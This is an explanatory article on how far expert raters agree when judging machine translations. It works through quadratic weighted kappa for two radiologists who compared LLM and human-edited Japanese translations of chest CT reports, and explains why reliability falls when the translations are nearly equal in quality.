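# Agreement among expert raters of machine translation, and the risk of relying on one rater

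## How people rate translations and why their agreement is measured

Machine translation is the use of software to translate text from one language into another. Researchers ask people to rate a program's translations to judge how well it works. Inter-rater agreement is the extent to which different people give the same translation the same rating, and it is often poor. When the raters are experts and all the translations are good, agreement can fall to about the level expected by chance.

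In *Blinded Radiologist and LLM-Based Evaluation of LLM-Generated Japanese Translations*, Yamagishi, Takamatsu and colleagues (2026) studied two Japanese translations of each of 150 English reports on chest CT scans. One was the unedited output of a large language model (LLM), DeepSeek-V3.2. The other began as output from a different model, which a radiology resident corrected and a board-certified radiologist then refined. Two radiologists, one board-certified and one a resident, compared the translations without knowing which was which. For overall quality, the board-certified radiologist preferred the LLM's version in 51% of reports and the human-edited version in 29%. The resident preferred the human-edited version, by 40% to 21%. With only one of these raters, the study would have had a clear result, but that result would have depended on which rater it used.

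A rater is a person who judges translations. Expert raters are professional translators or specialists in the text's field, like these radiologists. An item is one thing rated, here a pair of translations of the same report. A system is whatever produced the translations, which can be a model, a human translator, or a model followed by a human editor.

### Why there is no answer key

A source text has many acceptable translations. A radiologist writing in Japanese can record a normal finding as a full sentence, literally "pleural effusion is not recognised", or as a clipped "no pleural effusion", and a dictionary can't show which is better. Automatic scoring methods compare a translation with reference translations that people wrote in advance and count the overlap in wording. Graham, Baldwin and colleagues (2012) pointed out in *Measurement of Progress in Machine Translation* that this favours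 translations that happen to resemble the reference over equally valid ones with different wording. Even deciding what counts as an error takes judgment. *From Outliers to Errors* (2026), an audit of LLM translations from Pali, the language of early Buddhist scriptures, uses the label "valid variation" to separate defensible differences of style or interpretation from real mistakes.

Human judgment is the standard for translation quality, and WMT, an annual conference whose organisers rank competing translation systems, relies on it. Its *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) used automatic scores, with a warning that a more reliable human ranking would replace it. For the next campaign, WMT (2026) dropped the preliminary automatic ranking and planned to provide no human reference translations for many language pairs.

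Nobody can mark the raters' own ratings right or wrong, but researchers can check whether a second rater, working alone, gives the same ratings. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) explain in *MQM Re-Annotation* that because a ground truth is hard to define, they took higher agreement between two separate groups of professional translators as their evidence that a new rating procedure was better.

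### Ways of rating a translation

The oldest way to rate translations is to score them, and for a long time raters used a short scale. Callison-Burch, Fordyce and colleagues (2007), in *(Meta-) Evaluation of Machine Translation*, used the standard pair of five-point scales. Adequacy measures how much of the meaning survives, from 5 for "All" to 1 for "None", and fluency runs from 5 for "Flawless English" to 1 for "Incomprehensible". A smooth sentence that leaves out a third of the source's content might get 5 for fluency and 3 for adequacy. The raters had no instructions on how to quantify meaning or how many grammatical errors separate one level from the next, and many made up their own rules of thumb.

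A score from 0 to 100 has finer steps but the same problem. In *Analysis of the Annotations from a Crowd MT Evaluation Initiative*, Aranberri (2024) scored 782 Basque translations of Spanish sentences this way. In her notes, she wondered whether to deduct 5, 10 or 50 points for a wrong declension ending. For some sentences, she could have argued for a score 20 points higher or lower than the one she gave. Newer guidelines describe what ranges of scores mean. In *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), a score of 85 or more means the translation needs little or no proofreading, and 45 to 60 means it is usable only after substantial revision.

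In pairwise comparison, the rater chooses the better of two translations of the same source instead of scoring each on a scale. Some studies also let the rater call the two equivalent. The two radiologists chose translation A, translation B or "equivalent" separately for terminology, readability, overall quality and resemblance to a radiologist's own writing. If ties aren't allowed, a rater who sees no difference still has to pick one, so the data include a preference the rater did not have.

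In error marking, the rater highlights each faulty stretch of the translation. The best-known method is Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), which Markus Freitag and colleagues adapted to machine translation in *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021). An expert classifies every error by type, such as mistranslation or grammar, and by severity. A common formula subtracts 5 points for each major error and 1 for each minor one, so a passage with two major errors and one minor error scores −11.

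*Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) describes a simpler method, known as ESA, that drops the error types. Raters mark stretches of text as minor or major errors, then score the whole passage from 0 to 100. In one example, a system translated "I've entered the burrata dimension" using the German verb for entering data. The rater marked the verb and gave the passage 70. A sentence in which collards became cabbages and chard became lard got 17. WMT now relies on ESA. In its 2026 evaluation, raters marked 561,481 errors across 102,060 items from 48 systems (*In the Blind*, 2026).

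### Raw agreement and chance agreement

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same rating. It is simple to compute but can easily be misinterpreted. In an invented example, four people each compare the same ten pairs of translations, writing A or B for the better one and = for a tie.

| Pair | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
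| Rater 1 | = | = | = | = | = | = | = | = | = | A |
| Rater 2 | = | = | = | = | = | = | = | = | A | = |
| Rater 3 | A | A | A | A | A | B | B | B | B | B |
| Rater 4 | A | A | A | A | B | A | B | B | B | B |

Raters 1 and 2 match on eight pairs out of ten, a raw agreement of 80%. But each of them writes = nine times out of ten, so they would often match by chance. Chance agreement is the raw agreement to expect if each rater kept the same mix of ratings but assigned them to items independently of the other. Both would write = on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of pairs and A on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so chance agreement is 82%, slightly higher than the raters' actual agreement. They disagreed on both of the pairs where either of them saw a difference.

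Raters 3 and 4 also agree on eight of the ten pairs. Each chose A five times and B five times, so chance would give them only 50% agreement. The other 30 points most likely come from something both raters saw in the translations. Bojar, Ercegovčević and colleagues (2011) make the same point in *A Grain of Salt for the WMT Manual Evaluation* by noting that a psychic who predicts half of all die rolls correctly is far more impressive than one who predicts half of all coin tosses.

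Several measures of agreement correct for chance. Cohen's kappa divides two raters' agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, so 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. In the invented data, kappa is −0.11 between raters 1 and 2 and 0.60 between raters 3 and 4. Krippendorff's alpha works for any number of raters and many kinds of rating. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) applies it to marked errors. The intraclass correlation (ICC) suits numerical scores and is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between items, which statisticians call reliability.

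The choice of agreement statistic depends on the rating format. *RadJEPA* (2026) had two clinicians grade 500 machine-written chest X-ray reports. It measured their agreement with plain kappa for a yes-or-no flag and quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) for the graded score. QWK is a version of kappa for ordered categories, which Yamagishi and colleagues also used. The clinicians reached a QWK of 0.91, so medical experts can agree closely about machine-written text, at least when they grade one report at a time instead of choosing between two good ones.

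### Consistency and validity

Two raters may disagree because they hold different standards or because each scores inconsistently. To tell which, researchers give one rater the same items twice. Aranberri mixed 40 repeats into the set she rated, and her intraclass correlation (ICC) was 0.896 with herself and 0.768 with the 44 volunteers who had scored the same translations. Her set also included sentences that researchers had damaged on purpose, which she scored at about 10 on average, and such obvious cases raise agreement.

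Kocmi and colleagues used ordinary system output and had the same people redo their ESA ratings after a longer gap of two months. The new scores correlated with the old ones at only 0.40, while scores from two different groups of raters correlated at 0.48. If people cannot reproduce their own scores, some of the apparent disagreement between raters comes from each rater's own inconsistency.

High agreement shows that raters apply a common standard, but it doesn't show that their ratings are valid, meaning that they measure what matters. Aranberri noticed a temptation to go easy on serious errors that would be quick to fix, such as a wrong noun that changes the meaning of a whole sentence. Two raters who both did this would agree closely, but their scores would reflect editing effort more than translation quality. Graham and colleagues compare translation quality to the constructs of psychology,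 which can't be observed directly. Psychologists measure these constructs indirectly and check whether the measures that should be related are.

### Low agreement before 2015

As early as 2005, Miller and Vanni reported on PLATO, an American research programme on evaluating machine translation, in *Inter-rater Agreement Measures and the Refinement of Metrics*. Twenty assessors rated English output from Spanish and Japanese for clarity, on a scale from 0 to 3, and for coherence, with a yes or no for each sentence. Raw agreement was 0.80 for clarity and 0.66 for coherence, but kappa was 0.37 and 0.25. Miller and Vanni doubted that kappa was the right measure, because it depends heavily on how often raters use each category, and they planned to look for an alternative.

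They also noted that if all the output were equally good, nearly every sentence would get the top rating and chance agreement would rise sharply. They wrote that this should not happen in machine translation because the point of evaluation is to tell systems apart, which was a reasonable view in 2005.

Agreement between raters was repeatedly low in the WMT campaigns. In 2007, according to Graham and colleagues, kappa between raters was 0.28 for fluency, 0.31 for adequacy and 0.37 when raters ranked whole sentences from best to worst. WMT moved to ranking, and kappa was 0.44 in 2010, 0.38 in 2011 and 0.28 in 2012. Over the same three years, raters' agreement with themselves fell from 0.60 to 0.46. By one common rule of thumb, a kappa below 0.4 is less than moderate agreement.

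Even these numbers depend on how they are calculated. Bojar and colleagues recalculated the 2010 figure and got 0.49 with the professional reference translations among the candidates and 0.44 without them. Agreement was higher with them because raters easily agreed that they were better. The organisers had also assumed that "better", "worse" and "equal" were equally likely by chance. Accounting for how often raters actually chose each one lowered 0.44 to 0.40.

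Raters still disagree when they mark individual errors. In an early agreement study from around 2014, Lommel, Burchardt and Popovic deliberately chose translations with few errors and still found that people can analyse one error in several ways, even one as small as a missing plural -s. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) reports that the errors marked by separate rounds of human raters overlap with an F1 score of at most 0.51, where 1 would mean identical marks.

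### Single passages and whole systems

Most of these figures concern single sentences or passages. Developers and buyers usually want to know which system is better overall. Raters can agree on that while disagreeing about many of the passages, because random errors cancel out when researchers average hundreds of ratings. Kocmi and colleagues compared their ESA scores with MQM scores that other experts had given the same English–German translations. The rank correlations for individual passages were weak, at 0.23 and 0.25 in two runs. But when the researchers averaged the scores for each of the 13 systems, the two methods put about 95% of the 78 possible pairs in the same order. Aranberri's average scores for three systems were 78, 80 and 59, and her volunteers' were 78, 78 and 61.

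Averaging scores can reliably rank two systems only if their quality differs enough. In the English–Japanese experiment of Zouhar and colleagues, two raters' scores for the same translation differed by 17 to 20 points on average. The two best systems finished less than one point apart in all four versions of the experiment, and in one version they swapped places.

Averaging over more items also does not remove a rater's consistent bias. Severity, a rater's general tendency to score low or high, matters little when the same rater scores every system, because it shifts all their scores in the same direction. A rater-specific preference, a consistent leaning towards one system that other raters do not share, does bias the comparison. The two radiologists disagreed about which system was better across all 150 reports, as well as on individual reports. If this is because of rater-specific preferences,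 scoring another thousand reports would make each radiologist's result look more certain without resolving their disagreement.

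## Quadratic weighted kappa, worked through on two radiologists' ratings

The two radiologists who compared translations of 150 chest CT reports reached opposite conclusions about which version was better overall. That doesn't show how often they disagreed about individual reports, because two raters can favor different versions overall and still respond to the same differences if one is harder to please. Yamagishi and colleagues measured report-by-report agreement with quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), the usual statistic for ordered categories, and found almost none.

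### The study and its ratings

The 150 reports come from the validation set of CT-RATE-JPN, a Japanese version of a public collection of English chest CT reports. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote the first drafts of the human-edited translations.

Yamagishi and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3.2 for standard Japanese radiology wording and set some rules in advance, such as keeping "consolidation" (a region of lung filled with fluid or other material) as a loan word and translating "natural" as "normal". DeepSeek's translations were shorter than the human-edited ones and had more, shorter sentences, but used a similar variety of words.

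Radiologist 1 is the board-certified rater and Radiologist 2 is the resident. (Three LLM judges also rated the pairs, but the figures here are for the two people.)

On terminology, Radiologist 1 saw no difference in 59% of reports. On readability, Radiologist 1 preferred the LLM's version in 51%, while Radiologist 2 called the two versions equivalent in 75%. Since the two readability figures add up to 126%, there must be at least a quarter of reports where Radiologist 1 preferred the LLM's version and Radiologist 2 called them equivalent.

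The counts for overall quality were:

| | Human-edited better | Equivalent | LLM better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist 1 | 43 | 30 | 77 |
| Radiologist 2 | 60 | 58 | 32 |

Across the four criteria, raw agreement was between 28% and 37%. Two people picking one of three options at random would match 33% of the time. QWK was between 0.012 and 0.059.

### How the calculation works

Plain kappa treats all disagreements alike. If one radiologist prefers the LLM's translation, it makes no difference to kappa whether the other calls the pair equivalent or prefers the human-edited version. Cohen (1968), in *Weighted kappa*, extended the statistic so that researchers could count some disagreements as worse than others while still correcting for chance. Quadratic weights are the most common choice. Vaughn and Justice (2015), in *On The Direct Maximization of Quadratic Weighted Kappa*, set out the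 standard calculation:

1. Put the categories in order and count the pairs of ratings. Here the order is human-edited better, equivalent, LLM better. One rater's choices form the rows of a table and the other's form the columns, so each report falls into one of nine cells.
2. Give each cell a weight. The weight is the squared number of steps between the two ratings, divided by the square of the largest possible number of steps. With three categories, the largest distance is two steps, so matching ratings get a weight of 0, ratings one step apart get 1/4 = 0.25, and opposite ratings get 4/4 = 1.
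3. Multiply the number of reports in each cell by the cell's weight and add up the results. This is the observed weighted disagreement.
4. Work out how many reports would fall into each cell if both raters kept the same rating distribution but chose independently. For each cell, this is the row total times the column total, divided by the number of reports. Apply the same weights and add up. This is the expected weighted disagreement.
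5. Divide the observed figure by the expected one and subtract the result from one:

QWK = 1 − (observed weighted disagreement ÷ expected weighted disagreement)

If the raters always match, the observed disagreement is 0 and QWK is 1. If they disagree exactly as much as chance predicts, QWK is 0, and if they disagree more than that, it is negative.

Squaring the difference between two ratings makes large disagreements count for much more than small ones. On a five-point scale, a one-point difference has a weight of 1/16 and a four-point difference has a weight of 1, so one four-point difference counts as much as sixteen one-point differences.

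The weights also assume that the categories are evenly spaced. Vaughn and Justice mention the objection that when people mark essays out of five, the step between the two lowest marks may differ in size from the step between the two highest. This is less of a problem for pairwise comparison, because a tie is a natural midpoint between two opposite preferences. But the three options don't distinguish strong preferences from weak ones. A radiologist who slightly prefers one verb ending and one who has spotted a mistranslated finding both count as one step away from a tie.

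### The overall-quality ratings

We can calculate the table expected by chance from each radiologist's counts for overall quality. For example, Radiologist 1 preferred the LLM's version 77 times and Radiologist 2 preferred the human-edited version 60 times, so the expected count for that pair of choices is 77 × 60 ÷ 150 = 30.8 reports.

| Expected number of reports | Radiologist 2: human-edited | Radiologist 2: equivalent | Radiologist 2: LLM |
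|---|---|---|---|
| **Radiologist 1: human-edited** | 17.2 | 16.6 | 9.2 |
| **Radiologist 1: equivalent** | 12.0 | 11.6 | 6.4 |
| **Radiologist 1: LLM** | 30.8 | 29.8 | 16.4 |

The cells where the two radiologists' choices match (17.2, 11.6 and 16.4) add up to 45.2 reports, a chance agreement of 30.2%. The radiologists actually matched on 47 reports, or 31.3%. This is fewer than two reports above chance and gives a plain kappa of 0.017.

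For QWK, the expected counts add up to 64.8 reports in the cells one step apart and 40.0 in the cells with opposite choices, so the expected weighted disagreement is 64.8 × 0.25 + 40.0 × 1 = 56.2.

The published QWK and raw agreement then determine how many reports fell into each group. A QWK of 0.021 means that the observed total was 55.0, or 97.9% of the expected one. The radiologists matched on 47 reports, so the other 103 each added either 0.25 or 1 to the observed total. These add up to 55 only if 64 reports added 0.25, because one radiologist chose "equivalent" and the other didn't, and 39 added 1, because the radiologists made opposite choices.

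| Radiologists' choices | Weight | Observed reports | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 0 | 47 | 45.2 |
| One chose "equivalent", the other a translation | 0.25 | 64 | 64.8 |
| Opposite translations | 1 | 39 | 40.0 |
| Weighted disagreement | | 55.0 | 56.2 |

All three groups are within two reports of what chance predicts. The result is 1 − 55.0/56.2, or 0.021.

The radiologists also showed almost no agreement beyond chance about whether two translations differed in quality at all. They used "equivalent" 88 times in total, and 64 of those were in reports where the other radiologist chose a translation. The remaining 24 make 12 shared ties, against 11.6 expected by chance.

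When both radiologists saw a difference between the translations, they agreed on which was better about as often as chance predicts. Both chose a translation for 74 reports. They chose the same one for 35 of these and opposite ones for 39, while chance predicts about 34 and 40.

### Opposite leanings and unrelated choices

Radiologist 1 leaned towards the LLM's version and Radiologist 2 towards the human-edited one, so it would be natural to blame those leanings for the low QWK. An equivalent formula makes it possible to check. Vaughn and Justice showed that QWK can be calculated directly from the two lists of ratings, without any tables. In statistical terms, their result is:

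QWK = 2 × covariance ÷ (variance of rater 1 + variance of rater 2 + squared difference in means)

The variance measures how much one rater's scores spread around their average. The covariance measures how much the two raters' scores rise and fall together across items.

The two formulas are the same because QWK is one minus the ratio of the actual average squared difference between the raters' scores to the average expected if they chose independently. The expected average is the sum of the two variances and the squared difference between the means, which is the denominator. If the raters' scores rise and fall together, the actual average is smaller by twice the covariance, so one minus the ratio is twice the covariance over the denominator. The division by the largest squared distance in step 2 cancels out.

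To apply this, code a preference for the human-edited version as −1, a tie as 0 and a preference for the LLM's version as 1. Radiologist 1's average is (77 − 43) ÷ 150 = 0.227, and Radiologist 2's is (32 − 60) ÷ 150 = −0.187. The other quantities are:

- variance of Radiologist 1's scores: 0.749
- variance of Radiologist 2's scores: 0.578
- squared difference in means: 0.413² = 0.171
- denominator: 0.749 + 0.578 + 0.171 = 1.498

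With a QWK of 0.021, the covariance must be 0.021 × 1.498 ÷ 2, or about 0.016. Dividing that by the two standard deviations (0.865 and 0.761) gives a correlation of about 0.02. Radiologist 1's preferred translation of a given report is therefore almost no help in predicting Radiologist 2's choice.

Removing the difference in means, as if both radiologists had the same average preference between the two systems, reduces the denominator from 1.498 to 1.327 and raises QWK from 0.021 to 0.024. The radiologists' opposite leanings therefore explain almost none of the low QWK. It is low because their choices on the same report were nearly unrelated.

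With each radiologist's category counts unchanged, QWK could have been at most 0.72. It would have reached that value if both radiologists had ranked the 150 pairs in the same order, from those where the human-edited version did best to those where the LLM's did best, and differed only in where they drew the lines between the three categories. They would then have matched on 88 reports and never made opposite choices, but they would still have reached opposite conclusions about which system was better overall.

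The radiologists disagreed in two separate ways. Their opposite leanings led to opposite overall conclusions, and their unrelated choices on individual pairs led to the near-zero QWK. If training had persuaded both to lean the same way, their overall conclusions might have matched, but QWK would have stayed close to zero. This fits their later comment that many of the pairs were nearly indistinguishable.

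### QWK as a measure of reliability

With many items, QWK nearly equals a version of the intraclass correlation (ICC) that treats differences in the raters' averages as error, so it can also be read as a measure of reliability. *Some paradoxical results for the quadratically weighted kappa* (Warrens, 2012) credits this link to Fleiss and Cohen (1973).

This means that the radiologists' QWK can be broken down into sources of variation:

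| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Differences between reports that both radiologists responded to | 2% |
| The radiologists' different leanings | 11% |
| Everything else | 87% |

The 87% includes each radiologist's own inconsistency, along with any steady personal tastes that affected some reports and not others. Both radiologists could be perfectly consistent and still produce these figures if, for example, Radiologist 1 likes clipped phrases and Radiologist 2 likes full sentences. They would have had to rate some pairs twice to separate inconsistency from taste.

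A share of 2% also doesn't show that the radiologists were bad at the task. The "differences between reports" are differences in how the two translations compare, and they would be large if the LLM's version were clearly better for some reports and clearly worse for others. If the two versions were about equally good in nearly every report, the share could be small even with excellent raters.

### How precise the figure is

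A different set of 150 reports would have given a somewhat different QWK. The standard error measures how much the estimate typically varies from one such set to another. Cohen's earlier formulas for it rested on contradictory assumptions and seemed to overstate the uncertainty. Fleiss, Cohen and Everitt corrected them in *Large Sample Standard Errors of Kappa and Weighted Kappa* (1969).

For the overall-quality ratings, their formula for two raters whose choices are unrelated gives a standard error of 0.07. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate, so it runs from roughly −0.12 to 0.16. The data are consistent with little or no agreement beyond chance, but not with the levels researchers usually hope for.

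There is also no good evidence that the radiologists agreed more on one of the four criteria than another. The highest QWK, 0.059, is less than one standard error above the lowest, 0.012.

The approximation is sound for a study of this size. *Comparison of the null distributions of weighted kappa and the C ordinal statistic* (Cicchetti and Fleiss, 1977) found in simulations that it works with 20 to 100 items, depending on the number of categories. An earlier estimate had been 200. But a precise result requires more items than a valid standard error does. To narrow the interval to 0.05 either way, the radiologists would have needed to rate about 1,200 reports.

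The standard error also describes only how much kappa would vary if the same two radiologists rated other reports of the same kind. A different pair might agree more or less, and one pair is not enough to estimate by how much.

### What counts as good agreement

Researchers often translate a kappa into a word. Most of them use the scale that Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*, proposed:

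| Label | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Almost perfect | above 0.80 |
| Substantial | above 0.60, up to 0.80 |
| Moderate | above 0.40, up to 0.60 |
| Fair | above 0.20, up to 0.40 |
| Slight | from 0 up to 0.20 |
| Poor | below 0 |

All of the radiologists' QWK values count as "slight" agreement on Landis and Koch's scale. Landis and Koch themselves called the scale's divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for discussing one example. In that example, two neurologists, one in Winnipeg and one in New Orleans, read the same patients' records and sorted the patients into four categories, from certain multiple sclerosis to doubtful or none.

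The neurologists' ratings also show how much the label depends on the version of kappa. They chose the same category for 43% of the 149 Winnipeg patients. Plain kappa is 0.21, which is barely "fair". Linear weights, which count a disagreement in proportion to the number of categories between the two ratings, give 0.38. Quadratic weights give 0.52, or "moderate", because most of the neurologists' disagreements were one category apart and quadratic weights count those very lightly.

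Warrens (2013), in *Weighted Kappas for 3 × 3 Tables*, compared seven versions of weighted kappa for three categories and concluded that the same labels for strength of agreement can't be used for all of them. With ordered categories, plain kappa is almost always the lowest of the three main versions and QWK the highest. The radiologists' kappas follow this order but barely differ, at 0.017 for plain kappa, 0.019 with linear weights and 0.021 with quadratic weights. Changing the weights makes little difference here because near misses and outright reversals both occur about as often as chance predicts.

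A similar study shows that raters can agree much more closely with three categories. In *Ara-HOPE* (Alabdullah, Han and Lin, 2025), two native speakers with degrees in Arabic scored 600 machine translations from Levantine dialect into Modern Standard Arabic. For each type of error, they gave 0 for none, 1 for minor or 2 for major. QWK was between 0.37 and 0.55 for fluency errors, depending on the system, and between 0.12 and 0.28 for adaptation errors, which cover unnatural or inappropriate tone and style.

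The comparison isn't exact, because those raters scored one translation at a time and many of the translations were poor. The raters found major errors in 62% of the weakest system's output. But the comparison shows that having only three categories doesn't by itself bring QWK down to zero. It also shows that agreement was lowest on style, which was a large part of what the radiologists had to judge.

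### The number of categories

QWK values from scales with different numbers of categories aren't directly comparable. QWK tends to increase with the number of categories, according to Warrens's 2012 summary of Brenner and Kliebsch's *Dependence of Weighted Kappa Coefficients on the Number of Categories* (1996).

Suppose the neurologists' "certain" and "probable" ratings are merged into one category, and "possible" and "doubtful" into another. The neurologists' opinions haven't changed, and their raw agreement rises from 43% to 74%, but QWK falls from 0.52 to 0.41. With four categories, a disagreement between "probable" and "possible" had a weight of 1/9 because it was one step out of a maximum of three. With two categories, the same disagreement is the maximum, so its weight is 1.

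Adding scores together can have a similar effect. Alabdullah and colleagues also calculated QWK for each translation's total error score, which has many more possible values than the score for a single error type. QWK for the total was between 0.50 and 0.63, and in every system it was higher than for fluency or adaptation alone. They point out that disagreements about the type of error often become small differences in the total.

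A pairwise comparison with three options therefore tends to produce a lower QWK than a longer scale. Yamagishi and colleagues could have offered five options, such as "much better" and "slightly better" in each direction. That would probably have raised QWK if the radiologists had agreed about direction and differed only about strength. But they disagreed about direction, so a longer scale would have raised QWK only a little.

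### Shared ties

QWK can also ignore agreement on the middle category. Warrens proved in 2012 that when the number of categories is odd and one rater uses the categories symmetrically, QWK doesn't depend on how often both raters choose the middle one. With three options, this means that one rater prefers each translation equally often. Warrens gives three tables that are identical except for the number of items on which both raters chose the middle category:

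| Items with a shared middle rating | Raw agreement | Plain kappa | Linear weights | QWK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| 21 | 68% | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 71 | 84% | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.50 |

Each radiologist preferred one version more often than the other, so the result holds only approximately for them. If they had rated another 100 reports and both called the two versions of every report equivalent, raw agreement would have risen from 31% to 59% and plain kappa from 0.02 to 0.30, but QWK would have fallen from 0.021 to −0.002.

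This follows from the covariance formula. A shared tie puts both raters at the midpoint of the scale, so it is no evidence that their preferences rise and fall together. It also pulls both raters' averages towards zero, which reduces the disagreement expected by chance from their opposite leanings but doesn't change their actual disagreements.

Warrens treats this as a flaw and recommends linear weights for reporting agreement on an ordered scale as a single figure. How much it matters depends on the purpose of the study. If a hospital wants to know which of two systems translates better, reports where both raters see no difference don't help it choose. If it wants to know whether it can replace a human-edited translation with an unedited one, those shared ties are the evidence it needs, and QWK can fail to reflect them.

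Shared ties don't explain the radiologists' low QWK, however. Both chose "equivalent" for only 12 of the 150 reports, about as many as chance predicts. Plain kappa, which does give credit for those ties, was just as close to zero.

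## Why agreement falls when two translations are almost equally good

The two radiologists' choices on individual reports were almost unrelated. Careless rating could cause that, but even careful experts' choices would be almost unrelated if the two translations of each report hardly differed. QWK measures reliability, so it depends on how much the items differ as well as on how well the raters judge them.

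### Where variation in ratings comes from

Suppose several experts score a set of translations. Their scores vary because the translations really differ in quality and because some experts are more severe than others. The rest is noise, which covers anything else that pushes one expert's score for one translation up or down, such as a lapse of attention or a dislike of a phrase that nobody else minds. Reliability is the share that comes from the real differences:

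reliability = real variance ÷ (real variance + rater variance + noise variance)

If two experts are equally severe, the rater variance is zero, and if their scores are typically off by about half a point, the noise variance is 0.25. When they rate translations that range from bad to excellent, with a real variance of 1, reliability is 1 ÷ (1 + 0.25) = 0.80. When the same experts rate uniformly good translations, whose true quality typically varies by only 0.2 of a point, the real variance is 0.04 and reliability drops to 0.04 ÷ (0.04 + 0.25), or about 0.14.

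The experts' scores for the same translation differ by about 0.56 of a point on average in both sets, so the experts haven't become any worse. *A comprehensive guide to study the agreement and reliability* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2024) defines agreement as how close two ratings of the same thing are, and reliability as how well the ratings distinguish between things within a particular population. A reliability figure from one set of translations therefore doesn't apply to another set, even with the same raters.

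More precise raters would help, but to bring reliability back to 0.80 on the uniformly good set, the experts would have to cut their typical error from half a point to a tenth of a point, a noise variance of 0.01. Each time the real differences halve, raters have to become twice as precise to keep the same reliability, and if the real differences are zero, no amount of precision is enough.

Reliability falls further when one expert is more severe than the other. If one scores everything half a point lower, reliability falls from 0.80 to 0.73 for the varied set and from 0.14 to 0.10 for the uniform one. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend checking for such systematic differences by calculating the ICC twice, once counting them as error and once ignoring them. A clear gap between the two values means that the raters' average scores differ.

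But that gap shrinks as reliability falls, which is why removing the two radiologists' opposite leanings barely changed their QWK. When translations are nearly identical, researchers have to compare the raters' averages directly.

### What has to vary between pairs

In a pairwise comparison, the raters judge how much better one translation is than the other. The real variance is how much the size and direction of that advantage vary from pair to pair, regardless of the average advantage.

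If an LLM's version were better than the human-edited one by the same amount in all 150 reports, the real variance between reports would be zero, even though the systems clearly differ. Both raters would choose the LLM's version almost every time, but QWK would still be about zero because almost all their ratings would fall into one category. If the LLM's version were instead much better in half of the reports and much worse in the other half, the systems would be equal on average, but the real variance would be large and two experts could agree almost perfectly.

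Reliability is low, then, only when the translations in each pair are close or one system is ahead by a similar margin throughout. The table shows the effect of a more uniform advantage, again with a noise variance of 0.25. The last column assumes that neither system is better on average, that raters can't choose a tie, and that the advantage and the noise are normally distributed.

| Real variance of the advantage | Reliability | Pairs where both raters choose the same translation |
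|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.80 | 80% |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 67% |
| 0.04 | 0.14 | 54% |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 51% |
| 0 | 0 | 50% |

Comparing translations in pairs also removes differences in how hard the source texts are, which help raters agree when they score one translation at a time. Some source texts are hard for every system, and experts can easily agree that the translations of those texts are worse. Suppose the quality of each system's translations has a real variance of 1, and the two systems' quality has a correlation of 0.9 because they struggle with the same texts. The real variance of the difference in quality is then only 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.9 = 0.2. If a rater scores the two translations separately, with a noise variance of 0.25 in each score, and subtracts, the difference has a noise variance of 0.5. Reliability is 0.80 for the individual scores and 0.29 for the difference between them.

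### Two studies of the same 150 reports

A year before the radiologists' pairwise comparison, some of the same researchers published ratings of the same 150 CT reports. In *Development of a Large-Scale Dataset of Chest Computed Tomography Reports in Japanese* (Yamagishi, 2025), radiologists scored GPT-4o mini's first drafts and the versions that radiologists had revised. The 2026 study used these revisions as its human-edited translations.

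| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Translations | GPT-4o mini's drafts and the revised versions | DeepSeek-V3.2's output and the same revised versions |
| Task | Score each version from 1 to 5 | Choose the better version or "equivalent" |
| Raters | One senior and one junior radiologist per report, from a larger group | The same two radiologists for every report |
| Difference between versions | Revisions scored 0.9 to 1.5 points higher | The raters leaned in opposite directions |
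| QWK | 0.410 for grammar, 0.522 for terminology, 0.408 for readability | 0.012 to 0.059 |

The variance account predicts this pattern, since the drafts were clearly worse than the revisions and DeepSeek's translations were not. But the paper reports one QWK for each criterion in 2025 and doesn't specify whether it covers both versions or only the drafts, which affects what the comparison can show.

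If the 2025 figures cover both versions, most of the agreement came from the difference in quality between them. If the senior and junior raters had agreed only that the revisions were better, the published averages and standard deviations imply that QWK would have been about 0.31 for grammar, 0.42 for terminology and 0.31 for readability, at least three quarters of each published value. The remaining agreement corresponds to a correlation of only 0.16 to 0.21 between the two raters' scores within one version. This would be better evidence for the mechanism than the comparison between studies, because the raters, scale and criteria stay the same.

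If the figures cover only the drafts, the drafts must have varied enough for two radiologists to tell good ones from bad ones. This is plausible because the radiologists' corrections included completing partial translations and replacing English terms that GPT-4o mini had left in the text, and experts can easily spot both problems.

Better translations don't fully explain the drop in QWK between the studies. Five categories tend to give a higher QWK than three. The raters were also different, and the description of the 2025 rating procedure doesn't mention hiding which version was which. If the radiologists recognised the raw drafts, they may have agreed more because they all expected those drafts to be worse.

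The change of format may matter most. Yamagishi also reported how often each rater scored the revision above the draft, so the 2025 scores can be read as preferences. On terminology, the senior rater favored the revision in 136 reports and the draft in none, with 14 ties. The junior rater favored the revision in 109 and the draft in 7, with 34 ties. Even if their preferences on individual reports were unrelated, they would have matched on 68% of reports and contradicted each other on only 4%. Both would have concluded that the revision was better, but QWK could still have been close to zero because both favored the revision in most reports. In 2026, the two radiologists matched on 37% of reports for terminology.

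In a debriefing after the ratings, both raters in the 2026 study told Yamagishi and colleagues that they often saw almost no difference in overall quality and that small points of wording had decided many of their choices. This is useful evidence, but both raters are co-authors of the paper and were looking back on their own disagreement.

The radiologists' ratings only partly match what they said. Each rated the versions' terminology equivalent in more than half of the reports. But Radiologist 1 rated overall quality equivalent in only 20% of reports, although that option was always available. Perhaps Radiologist 1 felt obliged to choose a version whenever there was any difference, however small.

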